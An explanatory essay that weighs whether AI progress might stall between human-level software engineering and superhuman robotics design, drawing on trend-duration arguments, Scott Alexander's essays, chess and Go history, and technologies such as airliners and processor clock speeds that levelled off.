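# Whether AI progress would stall between human-level software engineering and superhuman robotics design

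## What the question asks and why it matters for growth

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of the work of software engineers, but robots that could replace most manual labour do not exist. AI systems may or may not acquire the many abilities in between, such as running their own research, designing engines and circuits, and eventually designing robots better than any human team can. If AI stopped improving before it could design robots that build more robots, its effect on the economy would be far smaller. How plausible is it that progress would stall before that point?

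Human-level software engineering means that a system can carry out whole software projects about as well as a skilled professional. Superhuman robotics design means that a system can invent and engineer robots, and the means of making them, better than the best human teams. A stall just past the first level would leave a very different world from a stall just short of the second, so it helps to mark some steps in between.

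### From software to robots

Writing a function to someone else's specification is coding. Software engineering also includes working out what a vague request requires, choosing a structure, and changing a live system without breaking the things that depend on it. In a statement that NDTV Profit printed in *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that a team of Claude agents moved a critical production service from one programming language to another, and that the service now starts about 26 times faster. This is engineering in the full sense, but Anthropic chose the example itself, so it doesn't show how often such projects fail.

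Automated AI research is the next step up. A system at this level would decide which ideas for improving AI to test, run the experiments, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Much of that work is software engineering. The rest requires judgment, because large experiments tie up expensive chips and nobody can test every idea.

Automation also comes in degrees. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do), proposes three thresholds on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A field reaches adequacy when AI systems working alone would still make progress in it, even if slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as it already would in chess. Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy. She adds that the moment will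 be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

AI research produces better AI, which can then do better research. This loop may or may not sustain itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier. It saved time for researchers, including those at Xerox, which sped up work on the next copier. The effect was tiny and faded almost immediately. Similarly, a system could automate AI research and still never reach later steps such as superhuman robotics design.

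General engineering design covers things that have to work outside a computer, such as pumps, circuit boards, gearboxes and factory layouts. Software suits AI unusually well because an agent can run its code and learn within seconds, at almost no cost, whether the tests pass. A gearbox is harder to test because its parts wear and vary from batch to batch, its housing expands as it warms up, and some faults appear only after a year of use. Simulation catches some of these problems, but somebody has to build and test the gearbox to find the rest.

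Robotics design is a hard kind of engineering because every part constrains the others. A stronger finger motor adds weight that the wrist must carry, draws more current and gives off more heat near the sensors. A superhuman system could take a requirement such as "rewire old houses" and produce a machine design, the software to run it and a plan for a factory that could build the machine for less than the wages it would replace.

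AI systems might take these steps out of order, or without a gap between them. For example, a system might design good circuit boards before it can run a research programme. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, describes AI competence as climbing a ladder of engineering tasks, with complex and novel work that needs many layers of planning perhaps coming last. It suggests that such work may have diminishing returns to intelligence, and predicts that the middle period will take years, if not decades. The essay's low assessment of computers as software engineers is now outdated. Its point about layered tasks still holds, because small weaknesses in each layer compound across a project, and a robot has many layers.

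### Design, control and manufacture

Solving robotics takes at least three different abilities, and a system could have one without the others.

Robot control means operating an existing robot to do a physical task. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This figure measures how well the model handled the parts and doesn't show whether it could design a better robot arm.

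The opposite case, design without control or manufacture, also appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, designed three electronic devices: a USB speaker, a voice-assistant box and a handheld virtual pet. Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that engineers assembled and physically tested the devices, while the model had no connection to test instruments or manufacturing machines. The devices reportedly worked without electrical changes, but they went through no full electrical validation, thermal testing or commercial certification, and nobody intended them for serial production. This is a real feat of design, but the prototypes are still far from being products.

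A third matter is manufacturing robots in large numbers, which takes more than a brilliant design. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world made perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and they consider a rise to a billion a year, about ten times current car production. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with every doubling of the total ever installed. If robots followed the same curve, a hundred-thousand-fold increase in the total ever built would cut their cost by about 97.5%. The saving would come from what manufacturers learn by building robots, though MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of that learning to come from simulation.

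They name control and cost as the main barriers to capable robots, and they think better algorithms and larger AI models would solve control. On that view, design is not a separate barrier, because clever AI would lower the cost through better designs and production experience would lower it further. Anyone who expects progress to stall between human-level software engineering and superhuman robotics design has to reject part of this view, for example by arguing that AI could learn to control today's robot arms very well and still fail to invent arms cheap and durable enough to replace most workers.

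### Plateau, slowdown and delay

Forecasters often describe the inputs to AI progress in terms of effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Companies increase the number of operations by using more and better chips, while more efficient algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year and that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew more than tenfold a year (4.5 × 3 = 13.5). They estimated that effective compute increased by a factor of between 100,000 and a million from GPT-2, whose answers barely made sense, to GPT-4, a useful assistant four years later.

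Effective compute measures the inputs to AI development, and capability, the output, may not grow in step with it. A plateau is a lasting halt, or near halt, in the growth of AI capability, whatever happens to the inputs. A slowdown is growth at a lower rate. In a delay, capability grows as before but its physical effects arrive late. The claim that "AI will hit a wall when it meets the physical world" could mean any of these.

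Car workers thread bundles of wire through door frames by hand, a fiddly job that robots do badly. Suppose that in 2029 an AI system designs a robot hand for this job, and the design is as good as a competent engineering team's, but the hand is still slower than a person.

- In a plateau, companies train new models in 2030, 2032 and 2034 on ever more effective compute, and each designs a hand about as good as the one from 2029. Any improvement comes from human engineers, at their own pace.
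- In a slowdown, every new model designs a better hand, but a gain that used to take one year takes three. The hand that outdoes a person arrives in 2035 instead of 2031.
- In a delay, a model designs that superior hand in 2031, on schedule. Then the gear supplier has to build a plant and the carmaker waits for safety approval, so the first hands reach the line in 2035.

A visitor to the factory in 2034 would see people threading wires in all three cases. The difference would show up in new models' scores on design problems. Scores would stay flat in a plateau and rise slowly in a slowdown. In a delay, they would keep rising at the old rate while unbuilt designs piled up. Even these scores can mislead, because a test on which models already get nearly everything right goes flat even if the models are still improving, and a year or two of poor results fits a plateau and a severe slowdown equally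 well.

The distinction matters because a plateau inside the interval would change the long-run outcome, whereas a slowdown or a delay may change only its date. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for lags of a few years between more AI research effort and new technology, but they note that these would postpone the acceleration without cancelling it. A slowdown would also only postpone the outcome, provided capability still reached the upper end of the interval. In Cotra's account of how automated research leads to automated industry, she expects the AI systems produced by that research to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would then be mainly rolling AI out and manufacturing enough actuators (the motors and other parts that make a machine move). That work could take a long time, but it would still be a delay, and only a plateau would keep AI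 from designing the robots at all.

Human engineers would keep working during a plateau, using AI to help with their software and calculations. Good general-purpose robots might therefore still arrive, but at a pace closer to that of ordinary industrial progress.

### What lies on either side

Cotra points out on Planned Obsolescence that removing the people from any major sector would still cut its output by 100%. Ploughs and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but they would sit idle if every farmer stayed home. AI that replaces only desk work would not change this. It could plan the planting, trade the crop and design a better harvester, but people would still have to build and repair the harvester.

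MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the world's stock of machines has never grown explosively because machines have so far complemented human labour. A factory owner who keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. Such work is a large part of the economy, since manufacturing, mining and construction account for around a quarter of both world output and the workforce.

Superhuman robotics design could remove the constraint of human labour. Robots would do the mining, assembly and construction, and some of what they made would be more robots, power plants and chips to run more AI. Accelerating physical production of this kind is called an industrial explosion, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that output might double every few years or even months during one. AI confined to desk work can also multiply by running more copies of itself, but it depends on people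 to build the chips and power stations those copies need.

Neither end of this range is a sharp threshold. A system that could automate research but not robotics could still speed up science a great deal and direct human workers through physical tasks it could not do itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to design the first advanced robots and manage the people who build them in this way, so they expect a fairly gradual start. Human-designed robots could also set off the same growth if they were cheap and capable enough, but superhuman robotics design marks the point at which human engineers no longer determine how fast robots improve.

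### The systems of late 2026

The best AI systems of November 2026 are at or slightly short of the first step, partway into the second and just beginning the third. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that works for days on loosely defined engineering projects but scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects. Its predecessor, released ten weeks earlier, scored 17.9%. In AI research, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded in October at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3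 times. The company's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. In physical engineering, the evidence includes the three small devices. Fable 5.2 also scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a set of simulated robot tasks, against 27.6% for its predecessor, but Anthropic ran that test itself, and it measures robot control; none of these results involves designing a robot.

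## The argument that a stop in this interval would be a coincidence

Some people expect AI to transform desk work but never to design the robots that would replace most manual workers. They are relying on a plateau somewhere between the two, and a natural reply is that it would be an odd coincidence for progress to stop just there. In steps, the reply runs:

1. AI progress could stop at many levels of capability, some short of the interval and some far beyond it.
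2. Nothing singles out the interval between human-level software engineering and superhuman robotics design as a likelier stopping place than the rest of that range.
3. A stop inside the interval is therefore only as likely as the interval's share of the range makes it.
4. So a forecast that relies on a stop there needs a specific reason.

A driver with a broken fuel gauge will run out of petrol somewhere, but anyone who predicts that it will happen between two particular villages needs a reason, such as a steep pass on that stretch. Likewise, anyone who predicts that AI progress will stall between human-level software engineering and superhuman robotics design needs to explain why it would stall there. This doesn't show that progress will continue through the interval. It could still stall there by chance, and the argument gets weaker as the interval gets wider because a chance stall becomes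 more likely.

People who are certain that AI will cross the interval also need a reason. The long run of past progress is some evidence for their view, and there is a simple way to estimate how strong it is.

### The chance that a trend ends within a given time

Suppose someone observes a trend at a random moment in its duration, when it has lasted *a* years. The fraction of its duration that has passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next *t* years only if its total duration is less than *a* + *t* years, which means the fraction passed is more than *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of that is 1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*), or *t*/(*a* + *t*).

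Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took over AI research after 2012, so the trend's age, *a*, is 14 years. If crossing the interval takes 3 years, the chance that the trend ends on the way is 3/17, or about 18%, so a stop would be a moderate surprise. If it takes 10 years, the chance is 10/24, or about 42%, and a stop would hardly be a coincidence.

People disagree by much more than that about the width of the interval. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of 50 years. Self-sufficiency is a later milestone than robotics design, because the robots must also be built, but under this formula a 50-year crossing would have a 78% chance of failing.

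The starting date matters as well:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within 3 years | Ends within 10 years | Ends within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning takes over (2012) | 14 | 18% | 42% | 78% |
| The transformer, the design behind today's language models (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% | 85% |
| Very large training runs (2019) | 7 | 30% | 59% | 88% |
| Models trained to reason at length before answering (2024) | 2 | 60% | 83% | 96% |

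The formula doesn't determine which starting point to use, so a sceptic can choose the bottom row, and an optimist can go back to the first neural networks of the 1950s and get about 4% for three years.

All these figures give the chance that the trend ends in any way, including a mild slowdown. A plateau is less likely, since a slower trend could still cross the interval. The figures also apply only if the crossing starts now. If human-level software engineering is a year away and the crossing then takes three years, the 2012 start gives a 7% chance that the trend ends before the interval and a 16% chance that it ends inside it.

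### Whether the present is a random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III published this rule in 1993 and tested it on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays then running. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within the range Gott had given with 95% confidence. But that range is so wide that the forecast is hard to get wrong. It runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age, which for a 14-year trend means from about four months to 546 years.

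Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the usual derivations of the rule fail. In a large group of dogs chosen without regard to age, half are in the first half of their lives, so the rule holds for the group. But it doesn't follow that a particular 12-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. Once we know the dog's age, its chance depends on how long dogs usually live.

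Caves, a physicist, was willing to bet on this. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten. He offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

The rule gives correct forecasts for a known age only if the chance of lasting beyond a given age halves each time that age doubles, without limit. For example, lasting beyond 20 years must be half as likely as lasting beyond 10. This means the thing has no typical lifespan. Caves concludes that the rule is the best bet when nobody can identify any time scale in the process, but that time scales are easy to identify for most human activities.

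AI progress has several time scales, and one is how long training runs can keep growing. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, the largest training runs would be about 90 times larger after three more years and about 3.4 million times larger after ten. Chips, power stations and budgets limit how long such growth can last, surely to less than 50 years.

Another reason the moment isn't random is that people are asking whether deep learning will stop short of robotics design because the systems have become good at software. Hardly anyone asked this in 2013. If a question tends to come up only when a trend is already far along, the person asking is more likely to be late in the trend than early, and the formula underestimates the chance of a stop. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, since people have also predicted the end of AI progress at many earlier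 points.

Ord gets nearly the same numbers without assuming a random moment, using a method of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Under this method, every year has the same unknown chance of ending the trend, and every value from 0 to 100% is equally plausible at the start. Each year that passes without a stop makes the high values less plausible. After 14 such years, the method gives a 17% chance of a stop within the next three years and a 40% chance within the next ten.

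This version of the argument assumes that the yearly risk of a stop is steady, or at least not rising too fast. Ord shows that the pattern still holds when the risk grows in proportion to some power of the trend's age, but not when it grows exponentially. The pattern therefore fails for people, whose yearly chance of dying rises exponentially in later life. The cost of AI progress has also been rising exponentially. It is unclear whether the risk of a stop rises with it, but if it does, 14 years without a stop are weak evidence about the next ten.

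The estimated chance of a stop also falls every year the trend continues, so it is lowest just before the trend ends. In 2036, the calculation would give a trend that began in 2012 only an 11% chance of ending within three years, however close the limit was. Ord calls estimates of this kind well calibrated but often inaccurate, because they err equally often in both directions, and sometimes by a lot. So 18% and 42% are sensible starting points for someone who knows nothing about what drives AI progress, but anyone who knows more should adjust them.

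### Alexander's essays on S-curves and new paradigms

The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of the coincidence argument in two essays of May 2026. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he criticizes the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. A sigmoid, or S-curve, rises faster and faster and then flattens, like the total number of cases in an epidemic. Alexander accepts that AI progress must flatten some day, but he objects to the assumption that it will do so around the time somebody draws the graph. United Nations demographers have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters have made the same mistake about the growth of solar power.

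Alexander's main example is an analysis of METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. Their curve stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. A curve of this type is at half its final height when it stops accelerating, so the fit implied that horizons would never get much beyond twice their mid-2025 level. Alexander reports that the next model released deviated from the curve.

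Ge and colleagues had said they meant only to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer a rigorous one of their own. Even if their fit had been right, it wouldn't have put a plateau in the interval. Time horizons of a few hours fall short of whole software projects, so the stop would have come before human-level software engineering. METR's chart is also open to question. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, re-analyses the same data and proposes different estimates of the horizons.

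In their second model, which is more useful here, Ge and colleagues treat an AI model's ability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step, each with its own S-curve. In their fit, the base technology stopped accelerating in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared and took over as the main driver of progress. They also prove that a product of many such curves, spaced out in time, keeps growing until the last of them flattens. On this account, a long smooth trend comes from a series of separate breakthroughs and lasts only as long as new ones arrive.

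Alexander suggests that someone who can't predict the breakthroughs should use Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will on average go on for about as long as it has gone on already. In his example, an eruption of a geyser within the next hour seems likely to a passing walker if it last erupted ten minutes ago, but absurd if it last erupted 100,000 years ago. Dating the present era of AI from 2019, he expects about seven more years of progress and gives a 22% chance that it ends within two. The 22% follows from the formula above, with *a* = 7 and *t* = 2. He concludes that people who say AI will never reach a given level should either present a model of what drives progress or explain why they don't accept Lindy's Law.

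This is a fair demand, but the default is weaker than it looks. Alexander himself says that the best forecast comes from understanding the process, and that people who study AI's inputs expect scaling at the current rate to last "another few years". After that it may or may not speed up as AI improves itself. A few years is less than the seven the rule gives, so what forecasters know about chips and data centres suggests that the present pace will end sooner than the rule predicts, unless AI's own research makes up the difference.

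Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* addresses a different objection, that large language models (LLMs) will stop improving before they match people and that AI will then need a new paradigm, a basic design as different as LLMs were from what came before. Alexander applies the same rule to the wait for one. The transformer arrived nine years ago, so the median wait for an advance of that size is nine more years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for an advance of that size is sixteen years. The formula gives a 25% chance of an advance within *t* years when *t* is a third of *a*, which is three years for something as large as the transformer and about five for something as large as deep learning.

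If LLMs stalled inside the interval and a new design revived progress nine years later, the result would be a long delay rather than a plateau. A plateau would require much longer than nine years without such a design.

Alexander answers two objections. The first is that the easy discoveries have already been made. He replies that the number of researchers usually grows enough to keep the time between advances about constant, and that AI research has been growing unusually fast. The second is that a new idea takes years to produce results; the transformer, for example, came five years before ChatGPT. He replies that most of those years were spent building up computing power, which now exists. He adds that AI companies already have proposals for new designs but little reason to gamble on them while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stopped improving, he expects that progress would resume from the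 same point and at the same rate after a few months of confusion.

The last claim is the boldest, since nobody can know whether any of the proposals works until someone has trained it at full size. Alexander's own list of landmarks also has a 43-year gap, between the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1976 would have expected the next landmark around 1985, 25 years too early. The next gap should be shorter, because there were far fewer researchers then and computers were much less powerful. But a gap that long after 2030 would look very much like a plateau.

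Readers commenting on Astral Codex Ten argued that some abilities may not come from scaling at all. Several gave the example of continual learning, which means continuing to learn from experience after release, as a new employee does. One cited Steven Byrnes's argument that further training can't turn a system that learned by imitating text into a continual learner. Another replied that companies may simply lack the incentive to develop this ability, because they replace their models every couple of months anyway. Continual learning matters for robotics design because engineers learn a great deal from the failures of their own prototypes. A different reader complained that believers seldom compare their forecasts with the many failed technology forecasts of the past. Another asked sceptics to explain why a sequence that has run from chatbots to agents should end with agents.

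### Five conditions that would explain a stop here

A good answer to that reader has to explain both why progress would stop and why it would stop inside the interval. Five conditions could explain both, some better than others.

1. Research yields fall too fast. Many forecasts of a quick crossing rely on AI to speed up AI research. If every further gain in efficiency takes far more research than the last, the extra help soon stops mattering. By itself this would return progress to something like its earlier pace, which is a slowdown. It could bring a near halt if the growth of computing power also ended at about that time.

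2. The skills needed lack cheap automatic checking. Developers improve models by letting them try a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Code suits this method, but no quick test can tell whether a research direction is promising or whether a knee joint will last ten years. This condition would make the timing quite natural, because the quality that brought AI to human-level software engineering early is the one that later skills lack. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, denies that superintelligence in every field would follow soon after AI research is automatic. His title alludes to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

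3. Physical trials become the limit. If a gearbox takes a year to show its faults, and each design has to learn from the faults of the one before, then ten rounds of improvement take ten years, however clever the designer. Testing a thousand gearboxes at once helps with choosing among designs but doesn't make any of them wear out sooner. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* complains that forecasts of fast robotics progress are vague about exactly what AI would have to solve. This condition also fits the interval well, since it is where the tests move from the computer to the workshop. It points to a slowdown more than a plateau, unless the trials cost so much that companies give up on them.

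4. Chips, power or money run out at that date. Here the timing really could be a coincidence, because a shortage of electricity has nothing to do with whether AI can yet design a robot. Money is a partial exception. If AI that writes software earned too little to pay for the next generation of models, investors would stop at the level that had disappointed them.

5. People halt development because AI has become dangerous. In this case reaching the interval is what causes the stop. A system that can do its own research, or break into computer networks, might frighten governments into acting before it can design a robot. But the halt would have to bind every capable developer and last for decades. If it ended after two years, or if one country ignored it, the result would be a delay.

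The reasons also add up. If, for illustration, each of the five conditions independently had a 10% chance of stopping progress inside the interval, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A sceptic therefore doesn't have to be confident in any single reason, which somewhat weakens the demand for a specific one. The true chance of a plateau is probably lower, because the first and third conditions mainly slow progress and the fourth and fifth can be temporary. Shortages and failures might also occur together, because poor research yields would make investors less willing to pay for chips.

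### Whether robotics design has a ceiling near human level

On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith suggests another reason AI could stop near human ability, which is that people may already do some tasks nearly as well as possible. Smith says the mathematician Terence Tao would seem superhuman in a conversation about mathematics, but would sound like any other fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch or which films are best. AI may surpass Tao at mathematics and still never choose a much better restaurant than a thoughtful person would, because a much better choice may not exist.

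Smith cites several people who have made similar arguments. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, compares intelligence to the roundness of a ball, which can improve little once the ball is nearly a sphere. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance limits performance on some tasks. They predict, for example, that AI will not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people. The investor Clifford Sosin argues that better reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new facts.

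Robot designs seem easier to evaluate than restaurant recommendations, which depend on a person's taste and mood that the recommender can barely observe. An engineer can measure a robot hand's weight, price, grip strength and how many hours it lasts before it breaks. Human designers are plainly not yet near the limit of what is possible, where each generation of robot hands would be hardly better than the last. The human hand is light, strong and sensitive and repairs its own skin, and nobody can build anything like it at a price a factory would pay. Much better hands are therefore physically possible, though it may not be possible to make a cheap one from metal and plastic.

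Good design also involves searching through an enormous number of combinations, and machines should have an advantage at this. A human team tries a few dozen combinations of motor, gear and material, and its specialists spend much of their time explaining their constraints to one another. An AI system could consider all the constraints at once and test millions of combinations in simulation.

Parts of the work do resemble Smith's examples. Somebody has to guess which jobs customers will trust to a robot five years from now, and the best possible guess may be only slightly better than a good manager's. Somebody also has to guess how a new alloy will wear, but a laboratory can supply the missing data by wearing out samples. This is an instance of the third condition, which limits the speed of progress without setting a ceiling near human level.

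Smith expects AI to have a large effect on the economy even if the ceiling keeps it from becoming much wiser than people, because anyone can make more of it by building more computers, and because robots can extend it to physical work. He also thinks AI could learn the unwritten tricks of manufacturing. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Smith says nobody there could write down how, because the skill lies in thousands of small habits spread across its staff. Sensors and cameras on a production line might let an AI system learn such habits and then test improvements.

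Good robot gears probably depend on the same kind of craft. If Smith is right, a system could outdo the best human robotics teams by running many copies that work quickly and attend closely to detail, even if no single copy were a better engineer than the best person on those teams.

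## The historical record of machines passing human level and of technologies that levelled off

Chess and Go programs have gone from playing like beginners to playing better than anyone alive. Both games have long records of program strength, so if progress tends to stall around human ability, those records should show it.

### Chess, Go and other games

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. When two players' ratings differ by D, the weaker player's expected share of the points is 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), or about 9% for a gap of 400. A beginner is rated around 800. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014.

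Chess programs took 49 years to go from about beginner level to above the best human rating, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a history Katja Grace collected for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. The first complete chess program appeared in 1957, and in 2006 a program called Rybka was rated 2902, higher than any human before or since. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. The 1957 level is uncertain because Grace couldn't find where the rating came from.

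Chess programs kept improving after they reached the level of the best players. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the top 1984 program a rating of 1631, and Grace gives the top 2020 program a rating of 3558. The best rating therefore rose by about 31 points a year until 1984, 58 a year from 1984 to 2006, and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. Carlsen at his peak could have expected to score about 2 points in 100 games against the 2020 program.

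Programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that they played better than human beginners by 1987, and dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Programs spent most of that time in the lower part of the range. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old, and in September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Progress did not pause here either. In October 2017 a new version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke Jie, a gap of about 360 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

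Grace's group, AI Impacts, also gathered similar figures for draughts (*The range of human intelligence*), the video game StarCraft (*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020) and ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs (AI Impacts, 2020).

| Task | Stretch of human ability | Years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to best player | 49 | About 650 points stronger by 2020 |
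| Draughts | Respectable amateur to world class | About 40 | Researchers solved the game in 2007 |
| Go | Beginner to best player | More than 30 | Still improving in 2020 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 | Still improving in 2020 |
| ImageNet | Untrained to trained person | 3 | No figure |

Of the games here, only draughts has stopped progressing, because it has been solved and leaves nothing to improve. In Go, even the best human players were well short of perfect play. The essayist Karlsson describes how professionals began to play better after the release of Leela Zero, a free program that let them study why a machine chose its moves.

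So human level was not a barrier to progress in these games. But the games are a favourable sample. The table includes only tasks with a crossing time, which leaves out any task at which machines stalled partway. Games also give perfect feedback, since the rules are fully specified, every game ends with a clear result, and a program can play millions of games against itself overnight. Robotics design has no such quick test. The record is better evidence that robotics design has no ceiling at human level than that AI will pass that level quickly.

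### How wide the human range is

How long AI takes to pass through the human range depends on how much of the scale of ability that range covers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on Read the Sequences, that it covers very little. He says Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts in the same arrangement, and the distance between them is "tiny" compared with the distance from either to a chimpanzee. If that is right, Scott Alexander writes in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, an AI system might reach mouse level in 2020, chimpanzee level in 2030, the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level on 2 January.

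Alexander had found this convincing until he saw Grace's figures, which show progress taking decades where Yudkowsky's picture suggests days. Grace accepts that human brains are nearly identical, but replies that small differences between them can produce large differences in performance. Harmful mutations keep appearing in every generation, and breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse, even when the machine is hard to design or improve. She cites a Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100, and a 1957 study of laboratories by the physicist William Shockley, in which the top researchers were often ten times as productive as the least productive.

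The two claims are partly about different things, since Yudkowsky is comparing brain designs and Grace is measuring how long engineers took to move a program from one level of play to another. The width of the human range also depends on who counts as the bottom. Much of the range in Go lies between people who have barely learned the rules and those who have studied for decades, so it would be narrower if everyone had trained equally hard. Grace's measure is the useful one for a forecast about robotics design, because the question is how long the engineering takes.

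Grace's crossing times may not apply to robotics design, though. Suppose a crossing requires a certain growth in computing power, and that available computing power doubled every two years while chess programs improved. Over 49 years, it would have grown about 24-million-fold. At the recent 4.5-fold yearly growth of the largest AI training runs, the same increase takes about 11 years. This is only an illustration, because chess programs also gained from better algorithms and designing robots is different from playing chess. But under the trend-duration formula, counting from 2012, a crossing of that length would have a 44% chance of failing. Grace warns that most of her cases are board games, and that past crossing times would be a weaker guide to the future if AI started improving itself quickly.

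One of several explanations Alexander considers for the slow crossings is especially relevant to robotics design: a machine may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that its overall performance lands in the human range. For years after Deep Blue's victory, people could still exploit weaknesses in chess programs, and a person working with a program could beat either alone. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper of February 2026, questions whether intelligence can be ranked on a single scale at all.

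If abilities are this uneven, progress could stall near human level even if there is no ceiling there. A system might be excellent at choosing motors and gears but poor at predicting how grit gets into a joint. Its robots would keep failing in the field until that one ability caught up, however fast the others improved, and someone looking only at the finished robots would see no progress.

### Technologies that levelled off

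Airliners are the standard example of a technology that stopped improving in its most obvious respect, speed. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at nearly 600. The Boeing 787, one of today's newest long-haul designs, cruises at about 560.

Part of the cause is physical. As an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, shock waves form around it and drag rises steeply, so each extra mile an hour takes more fuel. Faster flight was still possible, and Concorde carried paying passengers at about 1,350 miles an hour from 1976 to 2003. But it seated only about 100, burned far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet, and couldn't fly supersonically over the United States, which had banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. Only 14 entered airline service. Most travellers preferred a cheap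 ticket to a short flight, so manufacturers worked on fuel economy instead.

The clock speed of computer processors, which is the number of steps a processor takes each second, hit a harder limit. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 million steps a second in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion in 2004, a 760-fold increase in 26 years. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6 billion. Engineers had controlled heat by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, but eventually they couldn't lower it much further without current leaking through transistors that were meant to be off. Computing power kept growing because manufacturers put many processors side by side on one chip, and modern AI runs on chips of that kind.

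Progress in the sound quality of recorded music stopped because listeners had no use for further improvement. The compact disc, introduced in 1982, stores 44,100 samples of sound a second, which is enough to reproduce every pitch an adult can hear. Later formats stored far more, but few people bought them.

These cases are famous because the technologies levelled off, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens, but they do suggest causes to check against AI. An absolute physical limit below human-level robotics design is very unlikely, because engineers' brains already do such work on about 20 watts each. A limit on one method, like the one on clock speed, is much more plausible. For example, training ever larger models might stop bringing improvements. Processor makers had another method available within a few years, and AI developers would need one too.

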